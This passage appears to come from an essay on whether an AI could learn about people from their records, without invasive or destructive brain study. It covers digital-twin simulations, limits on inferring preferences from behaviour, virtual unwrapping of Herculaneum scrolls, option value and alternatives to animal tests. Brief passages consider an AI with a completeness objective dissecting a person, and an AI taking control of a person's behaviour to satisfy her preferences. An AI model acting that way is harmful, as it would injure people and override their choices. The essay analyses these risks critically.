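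The choice of model may matter too. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, and their twins answered more like the model with no personal information than like the real people. Park and colleagues found the opposite with Opus 5.5 and their fullest records. Their simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. But when Peng and colleagues tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, their best correlation was 0.23.

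The type of question probably matters more, because Park and colleagues also got poor results when they moved from opinions to behaviour. In the economic games, participants chose how much money to share or whether to cooperate. The simulations with the fullest records, which included two-hour interviews about participants' lives, were wrong by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interviews did not improve the predictions, since the error was 0.27 using only demographic details and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone.

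*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to testing ordinary traces. In the study, models read text that people had written and tried to fill in personality questionnaires as the writers would. Most of the models' answers stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 did best, but the evidence that it had captured individual personalities was convincing only for some traits.

### One person in a new situation

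*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model that can predict behaviour in any experiment researchers can describe in words. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a record of 60,092 people making more than 10 million choices in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur receives the instructions and everything a participant has done so far in a session, then predicts the next choice.

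In tests on people whose data it had not been trained on, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice each person made, compared with about 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did better than the specialised models when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a gambling task.

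These situations were new, but Centaur had very little information about the people in them. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 neglects individual differences such as age and personality. Centaur adjusts to a person only through their earlier choices in the same session. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it did worse than GPT.

Critics doubt that Centaur responds to a new situation as a person would. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four tasks on which it did especially well and replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. If Centaur had followed the order, its predictions would have been very poor, because the real participants had never received it. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns,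 which might include a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, though, so the instructions made some difference. Patterns in people's choices are real facts about people, but they don't help predict someone's first choice in an unfamiliar situation.

Other critics complain that Centaur can do things people can't. O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, mentions that it can recall far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times. It is also less reliable without a human's choices to follow. Binz and colleagues had it play three tasks by itself and got humanlike results. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in some runs it didn't change its behaviour after the better option became the worse one, although the task was designed to test whether it would.

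More recent results are partly encouraging. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices could also apply to real people, although the task was similar to ones in Centaur's training data. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model that uses a person's behaviour in one kind of task to predict their behaviour in another. In a gambling task with two options, its predictions of how much each person would lose through poor choices had a correlation of 0.84 with their real losses. However, the predictions varied less than the people did, and a short laboratory task is much simpler than most real-life situations.

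Life outcomes have proved harder to predict. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported a contest in which 160 teams used data on thousands of American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict how each family would be doing when the child was 15. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in outcomes such as eviction. They predicted only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

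Nobody has properly tested whether a simulation can pass for a particular person in everyday life. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the evidence from Park's team concerns questionnaires and tasks. That evidence doesn't show whether a husband or close friend would find a simulation convincing, or whether the simulation would stay accurate over time.

### What harmless brain recordings add

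Brain recordings could show things that people don't write down or even know about themselves. Functional MRI is too coarse to map a connectome, but it can reveal some of what a living person is thinking about. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues scanned three people listening to stories for 16 hours each, and trained a model to connect their brain activity with meaning. The model could produce the gist of a new story from the listener's brain activity. It worked poorly on people it had not been trained on, and participants could defeat it by thinking about something else.

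This kind of scan reveals what someone is thinking now, but in 2010 Emily Falk and colleagues found some evidence that scans can also help predict behaviour. They scanned 20 people while they heard messages about sunscreen, then measured how much their use of it changed over the following week. Activity in one part of the front of the brain explained about 23% of the variation in this change beyond what people's attitudes and intentions explained. If this is typical, scans could add a lot to surveys, but a sample of 20 can easily produce a misleadingly large effect.

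Large studies suggest that individual brain features are usually weaker predictors of a person's traits than smaller studies indicated. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues used scans of about 50,000 people to look for connections between individual brain features and traits such as cognitive ability. Most correlations were close to zero, and the largest that held up in a second sample was 0.16. Combining many brain features gives better predictions, but researchers need data from thousands of people to find reliable patterns.

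Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activations to predict activity in broad brain regions, measured in scans of 94 people doing one of the model's tasks. Centaur's activations predicted this activity better than the original Llama's did, which suggests that training a model on behaviour alone can capture something about the brain. But they were predicting brain activity from a model of behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a scan would improve predictions of behaviour.

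### Missing information or noise

Some of the errors would remain however much anyone knew about a person's brain, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In the General Social Survey test, the best simulation was wrong 27.2% of the time, and people contradicted their own earlier answers 20.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates, about three-quarters, isn't necessarily the share of errors that are noise.

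A person's earlier answer isn't always the best guide to the next one. If someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, at random, two of their answers will match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. If every question had two options and people wavered at random, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer could be right between 79.5% and 88.4% of the time. The lower figure applies if people answer some questions yes or no with equal probability and never waver on the rest, and the higher one if they waver equally on all of them. On these assumptions, noise accounts for roughly 43% to 75% of the simulation's errors, but many of the questions have more than two options.

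Noise explains much less of the digital twins' poor performance. Even if only a quarter of the variation in answers between people were stable, a perfect model of the stable part would have a correlation of 0.5 with the answers, while the twins reached 0.20.

Poor predictions may come from failing to use the available information rather than from lacking information. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict. With the same interviews and surveys, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, although it had learned nothing more about the people being predicted. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study with data from about 208,000 people, which found that training models to be useful assistants makes them worse at imitating people. *How Well Do Large Language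 Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that models given elaborate descriptions of people behaved more alike, and that descriptions with only age and gender gave better predictions.

More of the same kind of record may not improve predictions much. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only 2.3 percentage points, from 69.4% to 67.1%. Adding survey answers to the full interview raised accuracy by 3.4 points. They suggest adding observed behaviour, such as a log of someone's computer use, to improve predictions in the economic games.

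An AI would therefore have several things to try before a destructive scan. Slicing someone's brain might reveal stable facts that their records leave out, if anyone learned how to read them. It would be much less useful for predicting answers that depend on mood, which would have been different the next day. For the economic games, an AI could learn more about how someone would play by watching them play once than from any of the records that Park and colleagues tried. People's choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average, while the best model was off by 0.24, an error it achieved by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

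## What traces leave undetermined

Better models may extract more from people's records, but even a perfect record of what someone did would not settle what she wanted, what she would do after an event unlike any in the record, or how her brain produced her behaviour.

### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker player called Alice. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Her opponent Bob is unlikely to have four tens, but he has been betting as if he does. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

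Perhaps Alice wants the money and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. The goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling makes sense either way.

Watching Alice play more hands would help, especially hands in which she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she is going to win and folds when she is going to lose, most people would say that she wants money. But they would be assuming that she is good at getting what she wants. Without that assumption, all of these explanations fit everything she does:

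| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win money | She does whatever best serves her goal |
| To lose money | She does whatever worst serves her goal |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits that look like good poker |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She does whatever best serves her goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann state this generally. A *reward function* $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation, for how much the person values it. A *planner* $p$ is the way she turns what she values into actions, including all her mistakes. Together they produce her policy, $p(R)=\pi$. Now define a reversed planner that treats every goal as $p$ would treat the opposite goal, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

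$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

If one explanation fits, so does its reverse. More observation cannot show which one is right, because both make the same predictions for every situation, including ones that Alice has never been in.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages that can express the reversal briefly. They also conjecture that the explanation based on fixed habits may be simpler than the truth. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger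 for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and errors would have to say how much of each price was error, while a list of the prices she would pay could leave that out.

People still judge each other's wants fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone. An AI that only predicts behaviour doesn't need them, since the rival explanations make the same predictions, but an AI meant to help Alice needs them to determine whether to help her win or lose.

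### What stays open when the choice rule is known

*Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer a reward function from behaviour. Most avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a rule for how people choose. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what such methods cannot determine even with unlimited data.

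If someone always picks the drink she likes best, her choices show that she prefers tea to coffee but not by how much. If she sometimes picks the other one, they can show more. A common rule, called Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of choosing tea as

$$\frac{e^{\beta t}}{e^{\beta t}+e^{\beta c}},$$

where $t$ and $c$ are the values of tea and coffee to her and $\beta$ measures how consistent she is. With $\beta=1$, someone who values tea 1 point more chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who values it 3 points more chooses it 95% of the time.

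Even under this rule, some feelings never affect a choice. Suppose a woman has a discount factor of 0.9 per period. She gains 9 points when she enters a certain room, loses 1 point for each further period she stays, and loses 10 when she leaves. If she stays for one further period, the visit is worth $9-0.9-8.1=0$ points. A visit of any other length is also worth 0, even if she never leaves. These points could describe a real pleasure in arriving and a real dislike of being there, but because they always cancel out, no record of her decisions could reveal them.

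She could reveal the dislike by answering a question such as "Would you rather have one more minute in that room, or nothing?" Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short stretches of experience determine the reward of everything that can happen, if her answers follow the Boltzmann rule. Comparing whole lives from the same starting point would not reveal the dislike, because the points would cancel again. The proof also depends on unlimited answers and on exactly how she makes errors. If she never made errors, her answers would reveal the order of her preferences but not their strength.

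Facts that traces leave undetermined can matter when circumstances change. Suppose a man's bus is late half the time, and his choices show that the trip is worth 5 points to him on average. It could be worth 10 points when the bus is on time and 0 when it is late, or 5 points either way. If the bus starts running late 90% of the time, the trip is worth 1 point on average in the first case and still 5 in the second, so we can't tell from records of his past choices whether he will keep taking the bus.

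Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a slight change in how the environment works removes any guarantee. In the bus example, values of 1,000 points for an on-time trip and −990 for a late one also average 5, but if the bus became late 51% of the time instead of 50%, the average would fall to −14.9. The records alone don't rule out these implausibly extreme values, but asking the man to compare a punctual trip with a late one would.

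Real people also don't follow the assumed rule exactly. Skalse and Abate find that an AI using the Boltzmann rule can have the wrong value of $\beta$ and still correctly rank every way of behaving, but that no other error in the rule is guaranteed to preserve that ranking. Inference is harder still when a person is learning how to get what she wants. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that an observer can infer such a person's preferences in some settings, and that no guarantee is possible in others.

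Stronger assumptions rule out more reward functions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that the reward function can be determined exactly if some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every situation. For example, if an AI knew that sitting still was always worth exactly nothing to the woman, it could rule out a hidden dislike of the room. But it would need a reason other than her choices to believe this.

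### What someone would do after a change

Knowing exactly what someone wants may not be enough to predict how they will react to a change, because their reaction also depends on what they think the change will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI systems, using the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments.

The observer knows that the AI wants patients to do well. The observer also knows how often they do well on each treatment, at each of two levels of blood pressure, and that the AI has learned these figures correctly. Then some patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. These are two models of the disease that the AI might have:

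| Share of patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In the records, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the added drug, under model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the added drug, under model 2 | 80% | 40% |

Both models match the records in every detail. The AI will choose B for the new patients if it has model 1 and A if it has model 2, so the observer can't tell which it will choose.

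However, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new condition was already common in the records. Observing the agent in several environments where someone has set different variables narrows the possibilities further. Their proofs assume an agent that picks whatever it expects to work best. People often don't, so an observer of people must also find out how they choose.

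Human records have an advantage here because they include disturbances to people's lives. Factories close, and workers who did nothing to cause it lose their jobs. Doctors assign treatments at random and publish the results. An AI that reads a report of a drug trial learns what happened when someone intervened, without intervening itself. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what anyone can infer from undisturbed data, so it doesn't apply to a written account of an experiment. An AI could therefore, without putting anyone out of work, learn a lot about how people respond to losing their jobs.

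Such reports mostly provide knowledge about kinds of people rather than particular individuals. They might show that people like Ana, who has never lost a job, usually look for work in the same trade after losing one, but not whether Ana would. They also cover only what has happened to people or what researchers have chosen to test, and some of the published results are wrong.

An AI can also learn from records how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert that experimented on a system and then used what it had found to reach a goal. In tests, the agents discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could do something similar after reading a few worked examples with explanations. But the agents had learned only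 how to experiment, so they still had to intervene on the system during the test to find the new links. An AI trained on human records might likewise know which experiment would settle a question about Ana, and so have a reason to run it.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that, in the decision problems they considered, any agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. If an AI trained on text handled many new situations well, this would be evidence that it had such a model. The theorem doesn't show that text contains enough information to learn a causal model of a particular person.

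### Different mechanisms, same behaviour

Suppose two lamps each have a single button. In the first, the controller has two states, on and off, and each press switches between them. In the second, the controller counts presses from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0, and the lamp is lit at 1 and 3. If both lamps start unlit, they respond identically to every series of presses. An observer who doesn't know the second lamp's count has 2 bits of uncertainty about it, and looking at the light removes 1. The other bit never affects the light, so the observer can learn it only by opening the lamp.

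Different mechanisms can also produce similar behavior in nervous systems, though the match is rarely so exact. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Circuits with very different connection strengths produced almost the same rhythm. Marder's laboratory later found that this circuit works similarly in different crabs at normal temperatures but can fail in different ways when overheated. A difference in mechanism may therefore be invisible in the records and still matter under unusual conditions. Doctors care about mechanisms because a drug can affect two people differently even if they behaved alike before taking it.

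Seeing the mechanism might also help settle what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two short programs that Alice could be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who read the program she was following would know whether she wanted to win, if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stood for that. Neurons don't have labels, so someone who sliced Alice's brain and mapped it perfectly would still need to work out which activity represented her chance of winning. That would require some of the same assumptions about people that an observer of her behaviour needs.

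### Who needs the missing part

Missing information doesn't matter to an application if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues say that such an application *tolerates* the ambiguity. For example, an AI looking for a flat for Ana may need to know only whether she would give up a garden for a shorter journey to work. For an AI with a completeness objective, the result is the model itself, so it tolerates no ambiguity, not even about the hidden bit in the lamp.

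An AI that serves people can also ask them what they want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only purpose is to make a person happy. It starts out not knowing what she wants and learns by watching and interacting with her. Russell says that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but "not ground truth". If King Midas had made his wish to such a robot, it would have checked whether he wanted everything he touched to turn to gold, including his food and his relatives.

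An AI that learns from examples has to know which questions to ask about them. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines training an AI to rate examples of happy people highly and suffering people poorly. It might conclude that anything human-shaped that claims to be happy is valuable, and build cheap robots that fit that description. A safe system would notice that its examples don't show whether brains matter, and ask the programmers. But it might spend one week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and not ask about brains until long after the programmers had lost interest. Soares considers finding the important questions an unsolved problem.

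Answers are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to them. A person who wants to lose but always lies about it would give the same answers as an honest person who wants to win. An AI has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, although even sincere answers can change with the order of the questions. But while people are alive to answer, the AI can ask again in different words, or describe its plan and see whether anyone objects.

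An AI that doesn't need every fact about a person could still harm her, because it could have a reason to interfere with her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI trying to satisfy an irrational person's preferences could often do better by taking control of her behaviour than by letting her make mistakes.

In an older proposal, the 2008 essay *Mirrors and Paintings*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI should get its idea of what is right from human brains rather than from people's answers, because people describe their own morals badly. He suggested that nanotechnology might scan the brains without destroying them, or that the AI might infer their contents from behaviour with superhuman precision. No such scanner exists, and the AI would still have to interpret what it found.

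It would also be hard to check the result. Suppose the AI scans a woman's brain and concludes that she really wants to leave her husband, and she denies it. The AI may have understood her better than she understands herself, or it may have a bug. The obvious ways to find out are to ask her more questions and to see how she feels after thinking it over. A destructive scan would make both impossible, unless it also produced an emulation accurate enough to answer for her.

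### When traces can replace invasive study

Whether traces are enough depends on what the observer wants to do with them:

| Purpose | Are traces enough? | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast how a population will act in familiar conditions | Mostly | A survey |
| Predict one person's everyday choices | Partly | More varied records, or watching her choose |
| Predict how she would react to something new | Not reliably | Results from similar people, or a mild experiment with her consent |
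| Do what she wants | No | Asking her, with some assumptions about how people choose and answer |
| Treat a disease of her brain | No | Medical scans and tests, and what doctors have learned from donated brains |
| Record every detail of her brain | No | With present methods, only dissection, which would still miss some of it |

For every purpose except the last, the best way to fill the gap either leaves the person unharmed or uses people who have already died. Killing her would usually widen the gap, because she could no longer answer questions or react to anything new.

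Good records might even lead an AI with a completeness objective to dissect sooner. In the main example of the simple model, the agent watched the object until period 34 before dismantling it. If it had records of everything it would have learned by then, it would dismantle the object immediately. Records delay the dissection only if they also reveal much of what the dissection would show, and traces reveal very little about which neurons connect to which.

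## Gentler methods and the value of waiting for them

When records don't contain what an observer wants to know, the observer can break the object now or wait for a gentler method. Scholars have faced this choice since 1752, when workmen at Herculaneum, near Naples, began to find a library of papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 had turned to charcoal.

Camillo Paderni, who looked after the finds, cut scrolls in half and removed the layers one by one, copying whatever he could read. This method destroyed hundreds of scrolls. Antonio Piaggio, a priest, then built a machine that pulled the papyrus open with silk threads. It did less damage but took four years to open its first scroll. According to *Investigating Herculaneum papyri* (2017), people tried mechanical, chemical and electromagnetic methods over three centuries and often left the papyrus partly destroyed or in fragments.

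*Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes how conservators damaged one scroll, PHerc. 1667, by trying to open it in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s. The last attempt produced ten fragments with a few isolated letters, and scholars classified the scroll as unreadable. By then its weight had fallen from 14 grams to about 6. In June 2026, Angelotti's team announced that they had read what was left without opening it.

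### How virtual unwrapping works

In *virtual unwrapping*, researchers X-ray the closed scroll and unroll the image instead of the papyrus. They first photograph the scroll from every side to make a 3D model of its surface, and use the model to build a close-fitting nylon case.

They then take the scroll to a synchrotron in Grenoble, a machine that produces very bright X-rays. A computer combines views from many angles into a 3D image with voxels 2.4 micrometres wide. Radiation is much less of a concern than it would be for a brain, because the scroll is not alive and its voxels can be more than 100 times as wide as those needed to trace a nerve fibre.

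The next step is to find the sheet inside the image. A neural network marks the voxels that probably belong to the written side, and software joins them into a mesh that follows the papyrus as it winds. Where the eruption crushed layers together, the mesh can jump from one layer to the next, so people have to correct it. PHerc. 1667 has 31 turns, and each took about 25 hours of manual work. The software then flattens the mesh with as little stretching as possible.

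The flattened image still shows hardly any writing, because the scribes used carbon ink, which looks almost the same as charred papyrus in an X-ray. Angelotti and colleagues trained a second neural network to detect ink, using three fragments that earlier opening attempts had exposed. Infrared photographs showed where the ink was, and the team matched these to X-ray scans of the same fragments. They then ran the network on the closed scroll, chose its most convincing results and retrained it on them, repeating this five times.

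A network that learns from its own results could learn to produce letters that aren't there. The team reduced this risk by giving it only patches about 0.6 millimetres wide and never training it on letters or words. Nine papyrologists then checked the text and accepted a reading only if the mesh lay tightly on the papyrus, the letters kept their shape when the software was run again, and other experts agreed.

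A different scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, provided a better check. A new, sharper scan directly shows its ink as bright deposits, which match the text that contestants found with neural networks in 2023. This is good evidence that such networks can find real writing, but less direct evidence for PHerc. 1667, where the ink is too faint to check in the same way.

### What researchers have read so far

Much of this progress came from the Vesuvius Challenge, a competition that the computer scientist Brent Seales founded in 2023 with the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By February 2024, CNN (2024) could report that contestants had read more than 2,000 characters of PHerc. Paris. 4, but Vesuvius Challenge estimated that about 95% of the scroll was still unread. These are the main results up to November 2026:

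| Scroll | What researchers have recovered |
|---|---|
| PHerc. 1667 | All the surviving writing, from the lower parts of 22 columns |
| PHerc. Paris. 4 | About 140 columns, now unwrapped |
| PHerc. 172 | More than 70 columns of *On Vices*, Book 1, by the philosopher Philodemus |
| PHerc. 139 | Some phrases and the title, *On Gods*, Book 8, also by Philodemus |
| PHerc. 211, 306B, 846A and 846B | First letters |

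The figure for PHerc. Paris. 4 comes from Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*, and the one for PHerc. 172 from the University of Kentucky, where Seales works.

The first letters in a scroll are still hard to read. Henderson and Nicolardi (2026), in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, describe a $50,000 prize for finding ten readable letters within four square centimetres. They reviewed 25 entries for that scroll, several of which had seven, eight or nine letters. The papyrologists could not agree on what followed the first eight letters for almost a month, until one team produced a slightly clearer image.

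Angelotti and colleagues count 659 catalogue entries for unopened material, including 179 scrolls that may be complete or nearly so. Correcting the mesh for those 179 scrolls would take roughly two to three million hours of work at the rate per square centimetre recorded for PHerc. 1667, so the Vesuvius Challenge competition now concentrates on automation. Its *Open Prizes* offers $800,000 to the first team to unroll another whole scroll from its list by June 2027.

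The papyrologist Federica Nicolardi told Adnkronos, in *I segreti della biblioteca perduta di Ercolano*, that "entire" describes PHerc. 1667 only as it survives today. Angelotti and colleagues think the title may have been in the upper part, which no longer exists. If the conservators of the 1980s had waited forty years, scanning could probably have revealed the text on at least some of the layers they removed.

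But the ink network was trained on opened fragments, so the gentle method also depended on earlier damage. Researchers needed only three fragments to start reading unopened scrolls, and they may need even fewer. RMF24's *Tajemnice zwojów z Herkulanum mogą wyjść na jaw* describes how Douglas Seiler wrote on modern papyrus, rolled it up and charred it with almost no oxygen. Researchers can test their software on these replicas without risking an original.

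### Leaving part of a site in the ground

Excavation takes a site apart layer by layer, so archaeologists cannot excavate the same ground twice. In 1956, UNESCO recommended that countries keep some sites untouched so that later archaeologists could excavate them with better techniques. It also recommended leaving "witness" areas within large excavations so that others could check the original findings. In 1990, an international body of conservation experts adopted a charter that similarly advises excavating only part of a site that is not under threat.

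China's terracotta army shows the value of waiting for gentler methods. When archaeologists uncovered the first warriors in the 1970s, the lacquer under the paint dried out and curled, and the colours flaked off within minutes. Conservators later found ways to keep the paint in place. The tomb of the emperor the warriors guard is still closed, so anyone who opens it will be able to use those methods.

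Research on ancient DNA also needs much less material than it once did. In 1997, Svante Pääbo's laboratory used 0.4 grams of Neanderthal bone to read fewer than 400 letters of DNA. In 2012, his group used less than 10 milligrams of a finger bone from Denisova Cave in Siberia to read a whole genome about 30 times over. That bone was unusually well preserved, but the group also had better chemistry, which could use single strands of damaged DNA that earlier methods wasted.

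Some samples now need no cutting. In 2023, Elena Essel and colleagues recovered DNA from a pierced deer tooth found in the same cave by soaking it in a warm solution, which left the tooth intact. The DNA came from the deer and from a woman who had probably worn the tooth as a pendant about 20,000 years ago.

A method that does less damage per sample may not reduce the total damage, because researchers may take more samples. Once geneticists found that the dense bone around the inner ear often holds far more DNA than other bones, laboratories began to cut or drill it in skeletons from around the world. By 2023, researchers had published genome-wide data from more than 10,000 ancient people. Sampling had become cheaper and more productive, so they had reason to sample many skeletons they would previously have left alone.

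### What it is worth to keep the choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop a wild area that it could never restore. Claude Henry independently studied irreversible decisions the same year. They showed that if waiting will bring new information, an irreversible step has a hidden disadvantage because it removes the chance to act on that information. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will take the irreversible step too often. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

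Suppose that an agent can destroy an object now and gain $D$ bits. If it waits for one period, there is a probability $p$ that a gentle method will arrive, which yields a larger number of bits, $G$, and leaves the object intact. If the method does not arrive, the agent can still destroy the object and gain $D$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ for the whole period, waiting is better if

$$\gamma\,[\,pG+(1-p)D\,]>D,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{(1-\gamma)D}{\gamma(G-D)}.$$

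Let $D$ be 1,000 bits and $G$ be 1,500, and let the period be 20 years. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, $\gamma$ is about 0.82, so the agent should wait if the chance of a gentle method is above about 45%. An agent that does not discount should wait if there is any chance of a gentle method, because it can always destroy the object later.

At a 50% chance, waiting is worth about 1,022 bits. If the agent instead had to commit today to a plan for 20 years from now, without knowing whether the gentle method would arrive, planning to destroy the object would be worth 818 bits and planning to use the gentle method 613. Both are less than the 1,000 bits available now, so the agent would destroy the object immediately. Finding out first adds 204 bits to the better plan, which is enough for the agent to leave the object intact for those 20 years.

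The agent may also learn more from an intact object later. If the agent expected to gain the equivalent of another 250 bits this way, waiting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a gentler method becoming available was above about 30%.

### When waiting is a mistake

An impatient agent may not wait even for a method that is certain to arrive. With a discount factor of 0.90 per year, 1,500 bits in 20 years are worth only about 182 now, so the agent in the example would take its 1,000 bits immediately. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Have Deciphered the Surviving Fragments of a 2,000-Year-Old Philosophical Treatise* describes how every generation since the discovery of the scrolls has had to decide whether to wait for better technology. For someone in 1752, the wait would have been about 270 years, so Paderni would not have lived to read the text. Even with a discount factor of 0.99,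 a text read 270 years later keeps only about 7% of its value.

Rivals can also make waiting pointless. If there is a 10% chance that someone else will destroy the object within 20 years and keep the results secret, the chance of a gentle method needed to justify waiting rises from 45% to about 72%. If the risk is 20%, the agent should not wait even for a method that is sure to come. Two researchers who would both prefer to wait may therefore each open the object because they expect the other to do so. Agreeing to publish their findings reduces this problem, at least if they want only the information.

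Decay, like a rival, weakens the case for waiting. At Star Carr, a site in Yorkshire where people lived about 11,000 years ago, waterlogged peat had preserved wood and antler. Archaeologists found that the ground had dried out and turned acidic, and that some bones had become soft and jelly-like. They dug up a large part of the site between 2013 and 2015 because leaving the remains in the ground no longer protected them. Some scholars also want to resume digging at Herculaneum, where more scrolls may still be buried, because Vesuvius could erupt again.

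The gentle method may also be impossible. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that such a method is possible and thinks that, if it is, there is a 60% chance of someone finding it in any 20-year period. The chance of success in the first 20 years is then 48%, which is high enough for the agent to wait. If no one finds the method in that time, the agent should become less confident that it is possible. Its estimate for the next 20 years falls to about 37%, which is too low to justify waiting, so it destroys the object. That decision would be reasonable given the evidence, even if someone invented the method a year later.

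### Replacing animals in experiments

Drug researchers usually can't wait decades for gentler methods, because a company needs to know whether a drug is safe before giving it to people. In 1959, William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three ways to reduce the harm to laboratory animals. *Replacement* means using something that cannot suffer, such as cells in a dish. *Reduction* means using fewer animals to get the same information, and *refinement* means causing less pain to the animals researchers still use.

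Researchers can now measure how poisonous a chemical is with far fewer animals than they once used. The traditional test found the dose that killed half the animals, and often used 40 or more. In a newer version, researchers dose one animal at a time. They raise the dose for the next animal if the last one survived and lower it if the last one died. This keeps most doses close to the one that would kill half the animals, so the test usually needs fewer than ten. The OECD, whose guidelines many countries follow, dropped the older test in 2002.

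In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, starting with those for monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs made from immune proteins. The FDA wants animal studies to become the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. Companies would rely more on computer models, existing data from people, and laboratory-grown human tissue, including *organoids*, small clusters of cells that imitate parts of an organ.

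Antibodies are a sensible place to start using alternatives to animal tests, since many are designed for human proteins and can act differently in other species. In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times lower than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. The monkey test was justified as a way to predict harm in humans, but it failed to predict this reaction. Researchers later reproduced the reaction with human blood cells in a dish.

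Animal tests are an imperfect standard more generally, so a replacement can be better without being perfect. In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues reviewed 150 drugs that had harmed people in various ways and found that animal tests had shown about 71% of the same kinds of harm.

The best results come from narrow questions. In 2022, Lorna Ewart and colleagues tested 27 drugs on small chips lined with human liver cells. The chips detected 87% of the drugs known to damage patients' livers and raised no false alarms, but the test was small and the researchers worked for the company that makes the chips. In 2017, Elisa Passini and colleagues used simulated human heart cells to predict which of 62 drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms, with 89% accuracy. That was better than earlier studies had reported for animal tests.

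Organoids can also teach us about an individual patient. In 2018, Georgios Vlachogiannis and colleagues grew organoids from samples of patients' tumours and treated them with the same drugs the patients received. No patient responded to a drug that failed on their organoids, and in 88% of cases where a drug worked on the organoids, it also worked in the patient. The study made few comparisons, but a doctor could use this approach to try several drugs on a patient's cancer without giving the patient any of them.

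These substitutes leave out most of the body. A liver chip can't show whether a chemical that the liver produces will harm the kidneys, unless researchers connect it to a kidney chip. An organoid can't show whether a drug will make someone depressed or affect her children. Cells grown from a person's skin have her genes but not her memories, so a brain organoid made from them would reveal very little about what she knows.

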